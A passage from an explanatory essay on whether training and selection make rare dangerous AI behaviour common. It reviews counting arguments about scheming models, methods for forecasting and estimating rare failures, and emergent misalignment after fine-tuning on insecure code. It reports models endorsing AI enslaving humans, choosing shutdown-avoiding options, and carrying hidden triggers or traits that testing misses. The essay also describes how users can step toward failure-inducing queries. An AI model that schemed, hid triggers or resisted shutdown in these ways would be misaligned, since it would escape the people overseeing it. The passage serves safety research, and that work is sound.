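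All these networks are small by current standards. The largest, Pythia-31M, is about a thousandth the size of many openly available language models. Most of the experiments also involved fitting a fixed set of labels perfectly, whereas developers train deployed systems partly by reinforcement learning, which has no such set.

### Random guesses near a pretrained model

Random sampling becomes practical for large models if it starts from a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added a little random noise to every parameter of language models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The share of altered copies that did better than the original on various tasks rose steadily with model size. Most of the better copies improved on some tasks and got worse on others.

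Gan and Isola turned this into a training method that generates thousands of noisy copies of a model, keeps the best and decides each answer by a vote among them. With 50 copies voting, the method mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although each answer took 50 times as much computation to produce.

The ceiling on selection applies to this method. If a developer keeps the best 50 of 5,000 copies, a dangerous trait can be at most 100 times as common among those 50, on average, as among all the copies. Reinforcement learning that reaches the same score has no such limit. But the ceiling is useful only if the trait is rare among the noisy copies, and its rarity among networks with entirely random parameters is no evidence that it is.

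The variants near a model depend on its training. Gan and Isola showed this by adding noise to the weights of a small network that predicts curves. After training on several kinds of curve, noise made the network continue a curve in many different ways. After training on straight lines alone, it continued them almost perfectly and noise added little variety. Without training, small amounts of noise had a negligible effect. Similarly, harmful variants of a language model may be much more common if its training text contained a lot of harmful behaviour. The experiments on language models didn't test this, because they used only useful tasks, such as mathematics, programming and chemistry.

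Later papers cast doubt on how much these copies had learned. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, left the model unchanged and added a random bias to the scores from which it computes each word's probability. On most reasoning tasks, this worked at least as well as changing all the parameters. They attribute the gains to varied outputs, selection and voting, rather than to many expert models near the original. Gan and Isola themselves found that some of the improvement came from better formatting.

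The winner's curse also affects selection among models. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, with 300 noisy copies at each of several noise levels. The researchers chose the 20 copies that scored highest on school mathematics problems and tested them on new problems. On average, only a fifth of the chosen copies still beat the original, and for six of the 18 models none did.

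### The counting argument about scheming

Some counting arguments conclude that *schemers*, models that pretend to be aligned during training in order to gain power later, are common. Carlsmith examined two such arguments in *Scheming AIs*, a report from 2023. The stricter one goes roughly like this:

1. A model with almost any long-term goal has a reason to behave well in training, if it understands that this will help it pursue the goal later.
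2. A very wide range of goals is therefore compatible with both scheming and high reward.
3. A model that doesn't scheme needs fairly specific goals to get high reward.
4. There are "more" high-reward schemers than high-reward non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to select a schemer.

Carlsmith puts more weight on a "hazy" version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward. Without some reason to think that training avoids them, he argues, scheming deserves substantial probability. He admits that this argument is not especially principled.

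Belrose and Pope (2024) replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. In the parody, a network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, but a network that overfits (fits its training examples but fails on others) can do almost anything on other inputs. There are therefore "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect training to select one.

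One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers to each. Of all the functions that fit the 992 examples, only about one in 2^614,000,000 gets more than half of the other sums right, which is 614 million bits of rarity. Judging by this count alone, the network would almost certainly fail, but networks do learn to add. Wider networks, which can compute more functions, also usually generalise better.

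Belrose and Pope also point out that bad solutions exist. Poisoned classifiers can fit their training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on new examples. In one experiment, the parameters of these classifiers were often close to those of a network that classified 98.5% of new examples correctly. Gradient descent still avoids the bad solutions.

They blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule of giving every possibility the same probability when nothing favours any of them. The probabilities it gives depend on how one divides up the possibilities. In the coin example, getting at least 600 heads is far more likely if every total is equally likely than if every sequence is. Counting sequences is right for fair coins because of what we know about how they land, not because it divides up the possibilities more finely.

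Someone who accepts the parody could still defend a count of goals by supposing that a model has a general ability to plan and a separate "goal slot", which training might fill almost at random. Belrose and Pope think this design is unlikely, because a system that can pursue any goal has to carry a lot of information irrelevant to its current one. They see a model's goals as mostly a way of describing patterns in its behaviour. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals explain some behaviour, such as buying a ticket to New York because you want to go there, and that a capable AI might plan in the same way.

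### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the modern idea of scheming, agreed that counting functions is never sound and argued for counting programs or parameter settings instead. One way is to count infinite strings of ones and zeros and run each as a program, which halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length, as in Cohen and colleagues' idealised predictor.

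The parody argument fails under this change, because a general rule for addition might take a few hundred bits, whereas memorising 992 unrelated answers takes about 14,000. Programs that add correctly therefore vastly outweigh programs that memorise, which matches what networks do.

The change also removes most of what made schemers seem numerous. Suppose that scheming requires $s$ more bits of program than honest behaviour, and that it takes $a$ bits to specify goals that make a model behave well for their own sake. Let $\ell(g)$ be the number of bits needed to specify a goal $g$ that would motivate scheming. If the rest of the program is the same for both kinds of model, the odds of a schemer against a non-schemer are

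$$2^{\,a-s}\sum_g 2^{-\ell(g)}.$$

The sum can't exceed one, however many goals it covers, as long as no goal's description is the beginning of another's. The variety of goals can therefore offset, at most, the bits needed to specify a schemer's goal. If $a$ is 100 bits and $s$ is 80, the odds are at most about a million to one in favour of scheming. If $s$ is 120, they are at least a million to one against.

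Nobody knows either number. A model trained on human writing already represents a lot about what people want, which could make $a$ small. But a capable model needs to plan and to understand its situation, which could make $s$ small. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning scheming requires matters more than the simplicity of its goals, so he finds this form of the argument weak.

Critics in the same discussion objected that weighting programs by length describes an idealised learner that nobody can build and which works quite differently from gradient descent. They added that "more parameter settings are schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. Hubinger agreed that it would be better to base the count on the closest available theory of real networks. Gaussian processes, which Mingard and colleagues used, are one candidate. But he said it is hard to derive a property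 like deception from that level of description, and nobody in the discussion produced a count on that basis.

### Does the overfitting example rule out scheming?

Carlsmith defended the hazy argument with an analogy. Suppose a city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday, it seems quite likely that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Now suppose we learn that Bob recently played golf, although the city has ten times as many cinemas as golf courses. Counting venues would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but it would be odd to become confident that he avoided Chinese food.

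The failure of the overfitting prediction would be stronger evidence if it revealed a preference in training that also counts against schemers. Carlsmith asks what that preference would be. A preference for simple functions might not count against schemers, because schemers may be simple. A preference for models that behave consistently on old and new data might not either, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both and changes only its visible behaviour.

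Belrose and Pope do suggest some reasons why training might disfavour schemers. Networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically at a subtle sign that it could now escape. They also argue that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires. These arguments are better than the parody because they concern how training selects models. But they are brief, and a small change in input can already change a language model's output a lot, as when adding the word "not" to a request reverses the answer. Models that write out their reasoning can also carry out much longer chains than a single pass through the network allows.

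Carlsmith also notes that two other arguments for scheming don't treat training as a draw from a set of models. In one, a model picks up a long-term goal by accident early in training and starts scheming once it understands its situation. In the other, training changes a model's goals until they produce the highest reward, and the nearest such goals happen to be a schemer's. Both depend on the path training takes, so objections to counting arguments don't refute them.

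### The same weakness in both directions

Any claim that dangerous models are rare or common depends on a measure, which sets how much weight each possible model gets. The chance that training produces a dangerous model is the weighted share of dangerous models among those that fit the data, multiplied by the factor by which training amplifies that share.

The experiment on odd and even digits shows how much the share of functions with few errors can depend on the measure. Among all $2^{100}$ ways of labelling the test images, about one in $2^{83}$ has at most three errors, which is 83 bits of rarity. When Mingard and colleagues weighted the functions by volume, the average was fewer than two errors.

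| What one counts | Networks that generalise | Schemers |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, all weighted equally | Extremely rare | Common, if most goals lead to scheming |
| Parameter settings that fit, by volume | Common in small experiments | Not measured |
| Programs, weighted by length | Common if a short rule explains the data | Depends on the unknown $a-s$ |
| Noisy copies of a pretrained model | Depends on the earlier training | Not measured |

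The strict counting argument fails if it gives every function or every goal equal weight, because the same method makes a badly wrong prediction about overfitting. The argument that random networks are almost never dangerous fails for a similar reason: useful models are also almost impossible under the measure it uses. The power-seeking theorems, which count reward functions, have the same weakness.

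Counting programs or parameter settings remains a viable approach, but it has not yet produced an answer. Using it to predict or rule out scheming would require estimating how much weight schemers get, and nobody has a method for that.

The hazy argument is still a reason not to treat scheming as negligible when there is little other evidence. It can't justify a precise or very high probability, and it should count for less as evidence about real training accumulates, including observations of misaligned behaviour after fine-tuning. Carlsmith accepts that good evidence about what training favours could quickly outweigh any counting argument.

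The strongest reassuring argument is that dangerous models occupy a tiny share of the volume that fits the data, and that training doesn't favour them much. Nobody has measured that share. The second claim has some support for the common behaviour of small networks, but the factor of nearly 60 in the digit experiment is an average over all the functions outside the shared set, and training could favour a particular rare function by much more. If dangerous models held a billionth of the volume, a factor of 60 would give each training run about a 1 in 17 million chance of producing one, while a factor of 100 million would raise the chance to one in ten.

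## Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

Every upper limit on how likely selection can make a behaviour is a multiple of the behaviour's base probability, so the limit is useful only to someone who knows that probability. It is easy to calculate for coin flips, but for an AI system the obvious way to estimate it is to run the system many times and count the failures. A behaviour that would occur a few times in a billion requests will almost never appear in a test of a few thousand.

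### What a clean record establishes

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each request. The chance that $N$ independent tests produce no failures is $(1-p)^N$, or roughly $e^{-pN}$, which falls to 5% when $pN=\ln 20\approx 3$. If no test fails, $3/N$ is therefore a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, because any higher rate would give that result less than 5% of the time.

A million tests without a failure support a failure rate of at most about 3 in a million, or 18 bits of rarity. If the developer then picks the best of 1,000 answers, selection can make failures up to 1,000 times more common, a loss of about 10 bits, which raises the upper bound to about 3 in 1,000.

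Repetition raises the chance of seeing a rare failure even without selection. On average, 1,000 flips of a fair coin give at least 600 heads once in 7.3 billion attempts, but in a billion attempts there is about a 13% chance of at least one such result. If a single failure would be a disaster, deploying a system a billion times carries the same risk as drawing a billion samples and always keeping the worst.

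| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Upper bound after best-of-1,000 | Most failures to expect in a billion requests, without selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 26% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 in a million | 3 |
| 22 billion | 1 in 7.3 billion | 1 in 7.3 million | 0.14 |

These figures also assume that the tests are independent and that the testers recognise every failure. Suppose a million tests consist of 1,000 answers to each of 1,000 queries. If one query in 1,000 always leads to a failure, there is a 37% chance that the test set contains no such query and all million tests pass. If the testers notice only one failure in ten, the upper bound rises to $30/N$.

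Test results can also mislead when developers use them to choose which version of a system to release. Suppose they run $N$ tests on each of 20 versions, all with a failure rate of $3/N$. Each version has a 5% chance of passing every test, so there is a 64% chance that at least one does and looks safe enough to release. Using $6/N$ instead of $3/N$ as the upper bound on the failure rate corrects for this if all 20 versions existed before the tests. But if the developers repair the system after each failure and run the same tests again, a clean result proves little, and they need new tests.

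### Learning from near misses

A test that records only whether an answer was harmful misses how likely a harmful answer was. Two queries may both get harmless answers, although one would get a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts and the other once in a trillion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, measured this difference and used it to predict failures that hadn't yet occurred.

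A query's *elicitation probability* is the chance that the model produces the behaviour in question when it gives one sampled answer to that query. For a specific harmful sentence, this can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. The calculation takes little compute and works even for tiny probabilities, but it leaves out all other wordings of the same information. The alternative is to sample hundreds of answers per query and count the harmful ones.

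The forecast then goes like this:

1. Measure the elicitation probability $p_i$ of each of $m$ test queries.
2. Convert each to a score, $\psi_i=-\log(-\log p_i)$, which increases with the probability.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, note the fraction of test queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction as a function of the score.
5. Extend the line to the fraction $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

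The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the largest draw approaches one of three types. If that type is the Gumbel distribution, the fraction of draws above a high level falls exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of that fraction falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues have only an informal argument for expecting the Gumbel type here, and rely mainly on how well it fits.

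The result is easier to read in bits of rarity. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that one query in $n$ reaches, a straight line means that

$$-\log p_n = K\,n^{-c}$$

for some positive constants $K$ and $c$. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the bits of rarity of the worst query by the same factor. In the following made-up example, that factor is two thirds:

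| Queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Bits of rarity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 19.9 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | 8.9 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | 5.9 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | 3.9 | Forecast |

A conventional test that drew one answer to each of the first 1,000 queries would almost certainly find nothing wrong.

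Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. *Worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries. *Behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 50%. *Aggregate risk* is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers every query once, and it can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer will almost certainly produce at least one.

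### How accurate the forecasts were

The main experiment used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. The researchers gave the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

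They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a later experiment on misaligned actions.

| Forecast | Fit to the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
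| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned actions | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned actions | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For dangerous information, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, reports the higher figure of 86%, which the method achieved when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000.

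The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude means that some of the misses were very large. Even if all the forecasts in the successful 72% were off by a full factor of ten, the other 28% would have to be off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average to produce that figure. The misses were more often overestimates of the risk. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

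Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test closer to real use. They sampled hundreds of answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an answer as a success if it contained a key piece of the dangerous information. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.17 orders of magnitude on average. They were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

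The experiment on misaligned actions used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model what role to play. The model answered multiple-choice questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned option the more likely one, but in those cases the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The questions were also artificial, and a model's choice between two options may not predict what it does when it is free to act.

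Finally, they used the forecasts to plan *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke failures. A tester with a fixed budget could buy many queries written by a cheap model or fewer written by a better one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

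### How far the line can be extended

The ten highest of 1,000 scores span one factor of ten in rarity, from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. Extending the line through them to 100,000 queries takes two more factors of ten, and extending it to a billion takes six. Jones and colleagues describe the longer forecast as only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. They did not test any forecasts at that scale because they would have needed the true answers for a billion queries.

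The formula also implies that the worst query's elicitation probability approaches 100% as the number of queries grows, whatever the behaviour. That can't be right for a model that doesn't know the dangerous information. This error may help explain why the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

A more serious problem is that some failures give no warning. For example, a model might misbehave only when a query contains a certain password, which one query in ten million does. The scores of the other queries don't reflect this behaviour, so a line through the ten highest scores will miss it. The bad batch of coins poses the same problem, because a thousand runs of good coins provide no information about how often the mint produces bad ones.

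### When users look for failures

The method's main assumption is that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues studied only what happens when the number of queries grows, not when the kind of query changes or when people adapt their queries to the model's answers.

If no query is more than $K$ times as common in deployment as in testing, the failure rate in deployment is at most $K$ times the rate in testing. This is the quantiliser's guarantee applied to inputs instead of actions. When a product expands into a new country, $K$ might be 10 for most queries, but no finite $K$ covers queries in a language that the tests didn't include.

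People who want a failure can make $K$ much larger. Suppose a query causes a failure only if it has the right combination of 30 yes-or-no features. About one random query in a billion has it. But a user who can tell from the model's answers whether each change brings them closer can set the features one at a time, which takes at most 30 changes. This is the local search from the coin example, and it again depends on partial progress being visible. A model that refuses every unsuccessful attempt in the same words gives such a user much less information about their progress.

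A user who finds a query that triggers the dangerous behaviour can also tell others. A query that made up a billionth of the test distribution might then make up a thousandth of real traffic, and the original base rate would be almost no help in predicting how often the system fails.

Developers can also search for failures. Finding one proves that it exists, but doesn't show how often it would occur in ordinary use, which may be never. If developers find none, they may just have looked in the wrong place.

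### Estimating the probability of events nobody has seen

*Low-probability estimation* is the problem of estimating how likely a model is to do something too rare to observe by running it. Given a model, a distribution over inputs and a precise definition of the bad outcome, the task is to estimate that outcome's probability within a fixed computing budget. *Probabilistic Methods*, part of a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists it among the open problems in alignment.

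One reason to want such estimates is that models run many times in deployment. Another is that an event may be rare only under the distribution of inputs used for testing. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it infers that the year is 2032. Testers could show it fake news from that year, but it might detect from a wrong detail that the news was fake.

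Instead, testers could leave the details random. If ten details have 100 possibilities each, and only one combination convinces the model, the harmful behaviour has a probability of 1 in $10^{20}$. Nobody would find it by sampling. But a good estimation method could still show that the probability was far above zero, and developers could train the model to reduce it. In 2032, every real newspaper would contain the convincing combination.

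The most established approach is *importance sampling*, which draws from a different distribution $Q$ in which the event is common and corrects for the change:

$$P(D)=\sum_{x\in D}Q(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

One can estimate the chance of getting at least 600 heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses by using coins that land heads 60% of the time. About half of the runs of 1,000 tosses then reach 600 heads. Each of these counts as its probability under fair coins divided by its probability under the biased ones, which is at most about 1.8 in a billion, and the other runs count as zero. The average over 1,000 runs is typically within about 8% of the true probability. Matching that accuracy with fair coins would take about a trillion runs.

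Finding a suitable $Q$ for a language model is much harder. Wu and Hilton (2024) tried two versions in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. One raises the probability of each input token according to how much it tends to favour the unwanted output, and treats the tokens as independent. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time and favouring changes that make the unwanted output more likely. Both multiply an input's original probability by an exponential of its score, as the best policy under a KL penalty does.

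Importance sampling requires finding inputs that cause the event, which can be impossible in practice even when the probability is easy to work out. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits that look random. No known method could find an input that produces a particular output, but if the output is treated as random, its probability is about $2^{-256}$.

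They therefore also tried to extrapolate from the network's internal activity. Their best method of this kind runs the model on $n$ inputs, records the activity in its last layer and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the $n^2$ combinations would produce the unwanted output. With 65,536 inputs, there are 4.3 billion combinations, but a sorting trick avoids checking each one. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which may not be true even though they are uncorrelated.

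### Results on small transformers

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on language models with one, two and four layers. Inputs were strings of 21 to 34 tokens, drawn independently from eight distributions, such as Spanish words or fragments of computer code. The "bad" event was the model choosing a particular target token as the most likely next token. They picked targets for which this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion, and measured the true rates by running each model on 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, too few for the $3/N$ bound alone to fall as low as any of these rates.

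The two forms of importance sampling did best, followed by extrapolation from the last layer. A simple bell-curve fit was barely better than always giving the same estimate. Of the two importance sampling methods, the one that treats tokens as independent worked better on the smaller models and the step-by-step search worked better on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

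However, the scores came after a correction that nobody could make in practice. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's measure of error was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The penalty is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate, 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate and infinite for an estimate of zero. The methods often returned zero, so the researchers adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer who needed the method wouldn't know those probabilities, and so couldn't fit the formula.

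Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a measure for evaluating probability estimates that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest events because it never found an input that caused them. Extrapolation from the last layer didn't have this problem, but it tended to overestimate the probabilities.

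Parulekar and Liu's own method splits one very rare event into a series of less rare ones. For the coins, ten stages that each let through one run in ten would multiply to 1 in 10 billion, close to the true 1 in 7.3 billion. At each stage, the method keeps the candidates with the highest scores, copies them, and varies the copies at random without letting them fall below the current level. The cross-entropy method also refocuses on high scorers, but this method records the share that passes each stage and multiplies the shares to estimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu apply it to patterns of activity in the model's last layer instead of to text, so that it can move in small steps. But it starts from an approximate distribution over these patterns, and any error in that distribution carries over to the estimate.

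The new method beat the older extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models, and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model, when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the older method could do better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants a safe upper limit might prefer a method that overestimates, but the older method's tendency to do so on small models does not guarantee that it will on others.

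### Reading the probability from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to the more ambitious goal of calculating a network's behaviour from its parameters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe that requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of $10^{-18}$, so observing it would take about $10^{18}$ samples. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, using about 3 million samples in total.

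This assumes the conditions are independent. If a common cause made all three true together once in a billion inputs, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion. ARC hopes that an explanation of the network's structure would reveal such a common cause.

ARC's central conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for every type of network, some method can estimate average outputs from the network's structure at least as accurately as random sampling can with the same amount of computation. The method may use an explanation of the particular network, as long as the explanation is no longer than a constant multiple of the network's description. ARC hasn't fully defined which methods count as relying on structure, but the main rule is that they must never assume the network treats untried inputs like the ones already tried. That assumption would fail for a model that behaves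 well only when it is being tested.

ARC has made progress on networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for *multilayer perceptrons* (MLPs), simple networks in which each layer feeds into the next. The method starts from inputs with a known bell-curve distribution, then approximates the averages, variances and more complicated correlations for each layer from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output.

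According to Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, mechanistic estimation takes less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, for a given depth and sufficiently strict accuracy targets. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, though its unoptimised code often took longer to run. With about as much arithmetic as $N$ samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities of $1/(100N)$ to within 30%. If the event never occurred in $N$ samples, sampling could only have shown that its probability was below $3/N$, 300 times higher.

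The theorem holds on average over random weights, as the width goes to infinity. Trained weights are far from random, and the method doesn't yet work on trained networks, where the complicated correlations it leaves out may be the ones that matter.

The remaining gap is large. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained models from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match random sampling on most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by an ARC researcher, acknowledges that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and using it to improve an estimate. The researcher regards continued failure on simple examples as a serious warning sign. ARC has also spent little time on real inputs, such as the requests people send to a chatbot,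 which don't come from any known formula.

It may also be impossible in principle to read some networks' behaviour efficiently from their weights. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no efficient method could read its behaviour from them. ARC proposes to watch training and record structure as it forms, but no one has yet shown that this works. The organisation is still investing in the plan. In *Returning to ARC*, its returning executive director calls it "an ambitious bet" and promises to focus on it for six months.

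### Base rates for the selection bounds

Of the methods above, only plain testing can set an upper limit, with known confidence, on the base probability of the behaviour in a large trained model. The limit holds only if the test queries resemble those in deployment and the model doesn't treat the two differently.

Testing a model after selection often makes more sense than testing it beforehand and multiplying the resulting bound. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.1$ and a reward between 0 and 1, reinforcement learning can make a behaviour up to 22,000 times as likely, so a million clean tests of the original model give an upper bound of 6.6% for the trained one. A million clean tests of the trained model give an upper bound of 3 in a million, whatever the reward was. The multiplication is then needed only for later selection, such as adding best-of-n to the finished product.

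Testing best-of-1,000 directly and checking answers individually require the same number of samples to reach the same bound. A billion sampled answers are enough for a million tests of best-of-1,000, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million. If the developer instead checks all billion answers and finds no failures, the bound is 3 in a billion per answer, which multiplied by 1,000 is also 3 in a million for best-of-1,000. The bound from individual checks holds for any score later used to choose among the answers, but it requires judging a thousand times as many answers.

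Forecasts of elicitation probabilities suit best-of-n better than an average failure rate does, because best-of-n selects among answers to a single query. But they aren't precise enough to serve as a guarantee. If the forecast for the worst query is 1 in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, a developer would expect best-of-1,000 to give a harmful answer at most 9.5% of the time, when the real limit is 63%. The forecasts are more useful as a warning, since a developer who sees the worst elicitation probability rising steadily has a reason to act before anything goes wrong.

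Importance sampling could in principle establish much smaller base rates, as it does for the coins. But for a language model, an estimate of zero may only mean that the search failed, so it can't serve as an upper limit. Methods that work from the weights might avoid this problem, but they would first have to succeed on trained networks. Until then, supporting a claim that a large model's dangerous behaviour has 33 bits of rarity would take about 22 billion clean tests, and the result would apply only to the kinds of query tested.

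## What trained systems have shown

The most direct way to find out whether rare behaviour stays rare is to measure it before and after training, using the same questions and the same judge. The measurement before training is the harder one if the behaviour is too rare to appear in tests.

### A narrow task with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, made such a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They *fine-tuned* the model, or trained it further on a small, specialised dataset, using 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by an answer with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests.

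The fine-tuned GPT-4o also answered questions unrelated to code differently. Betley and colleagues asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had the ordinary GPT-4o score each answer for harm. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the fine-tuned one gave them 20% of the time. Some of these answers asserted that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

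These figures don't show the size of the amplification, because the measured starting rate is zero. If the original model had answered each of the eight questions 100 times, 800 harmless answers would put an upper bound of about 0.4% on its true rate, and the increase to 20% would be at least fiftyfold. But the results would also fit a true starting rate of one in a billion, which would make the increase 200 millionfold.

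The training answers consisted only of code, so nothing selected the misaligned opinions directly. The ceiling for a filter is also too high here to rule out any increase in those opinions. It equals one divided by the chance that the original model would write all 6,000 flawed answers unprompted, and that chance is tiny because the model rarely wrote insecure code.

Three comparisons narrow down the cause. Models didn't become broadly misaligned when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but they didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content.

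### Why code changes other answers

One hypothesis is that the same features (patterns of activity inside the network) drive many kinds of harmful behaviour. If so, training that strengthens such a feature to produce insecure code would also make the other harmful behaviours more likely. Wang and colleagues (2025), whose work Betley and colleagues review, found that training on insecure code strengthened a "toxic persona" feature, which then became active on requests unrelated to code.

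The coins from the bad batch show how this could defeat an argument from rarity. If one batch in a thousand is biased towards 60% heads, 1,000 flips from an unknown batch have about a 1 in 2,000 chance of giving at least 600 heads. But if about 340 earlier flips from that batch were 60% heads, the batch is about equally likely to be good or bad, and the chance for the next 1,000 flips rises to about one in four. The chance rises even though nobody selected for 600 heads, because the earlier flips favour a hidden cause, the bias, that makes 600 heads likely.

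On this picture, flawed code is evidence of a malicious author only if the user didn't ask for it, which fits the comparisons. But a neural network doesn't weigh evidence as an ideal statistician would. If a malicious author were only twice as likely as a helpful one to give each flawed answer, 33 answers would cancel 33 bits of rarity, and 6,000 would leave the statistician almost no doubt. 80% of GPT-4o's answers still weren't misaligned.

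Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after fine-tuning a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so the effect doesn't depend on earlier safety training. The base model answered everything with code, so they had to embed their questions in a program, which makes it harder to distinguish a misaligned answer from insecure code. They also tested models every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the models trained on insecure code assigned steadily more probability to misaligned choices, while their coding performance kept improving. Stopping training early therefore wouldn't cleanly separate the coding gains from the misalignment.

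The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the prompt. The fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers when they had to write them as Python programs, a format closer to their training data. In another experiment, the training data consisted of number sequences from a model told to be "evil and misaligned", and the effect was strongest when the questions imitated the format of those sequences. Fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when a message contains a trigger, so testers who don't know the trigger could measure a rate of 0% both before and after fine-tuning.

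Filtering training data by its visible content may not prevent misalignment. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 wrote number sequences. The researchers discarded any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666 or 187, the California penal code section for murder. Training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

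### How firm the numbers are

A rate of 20% also depends on what counts as misaligned. Under the usual rule, as described in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, above 50 for coherence.

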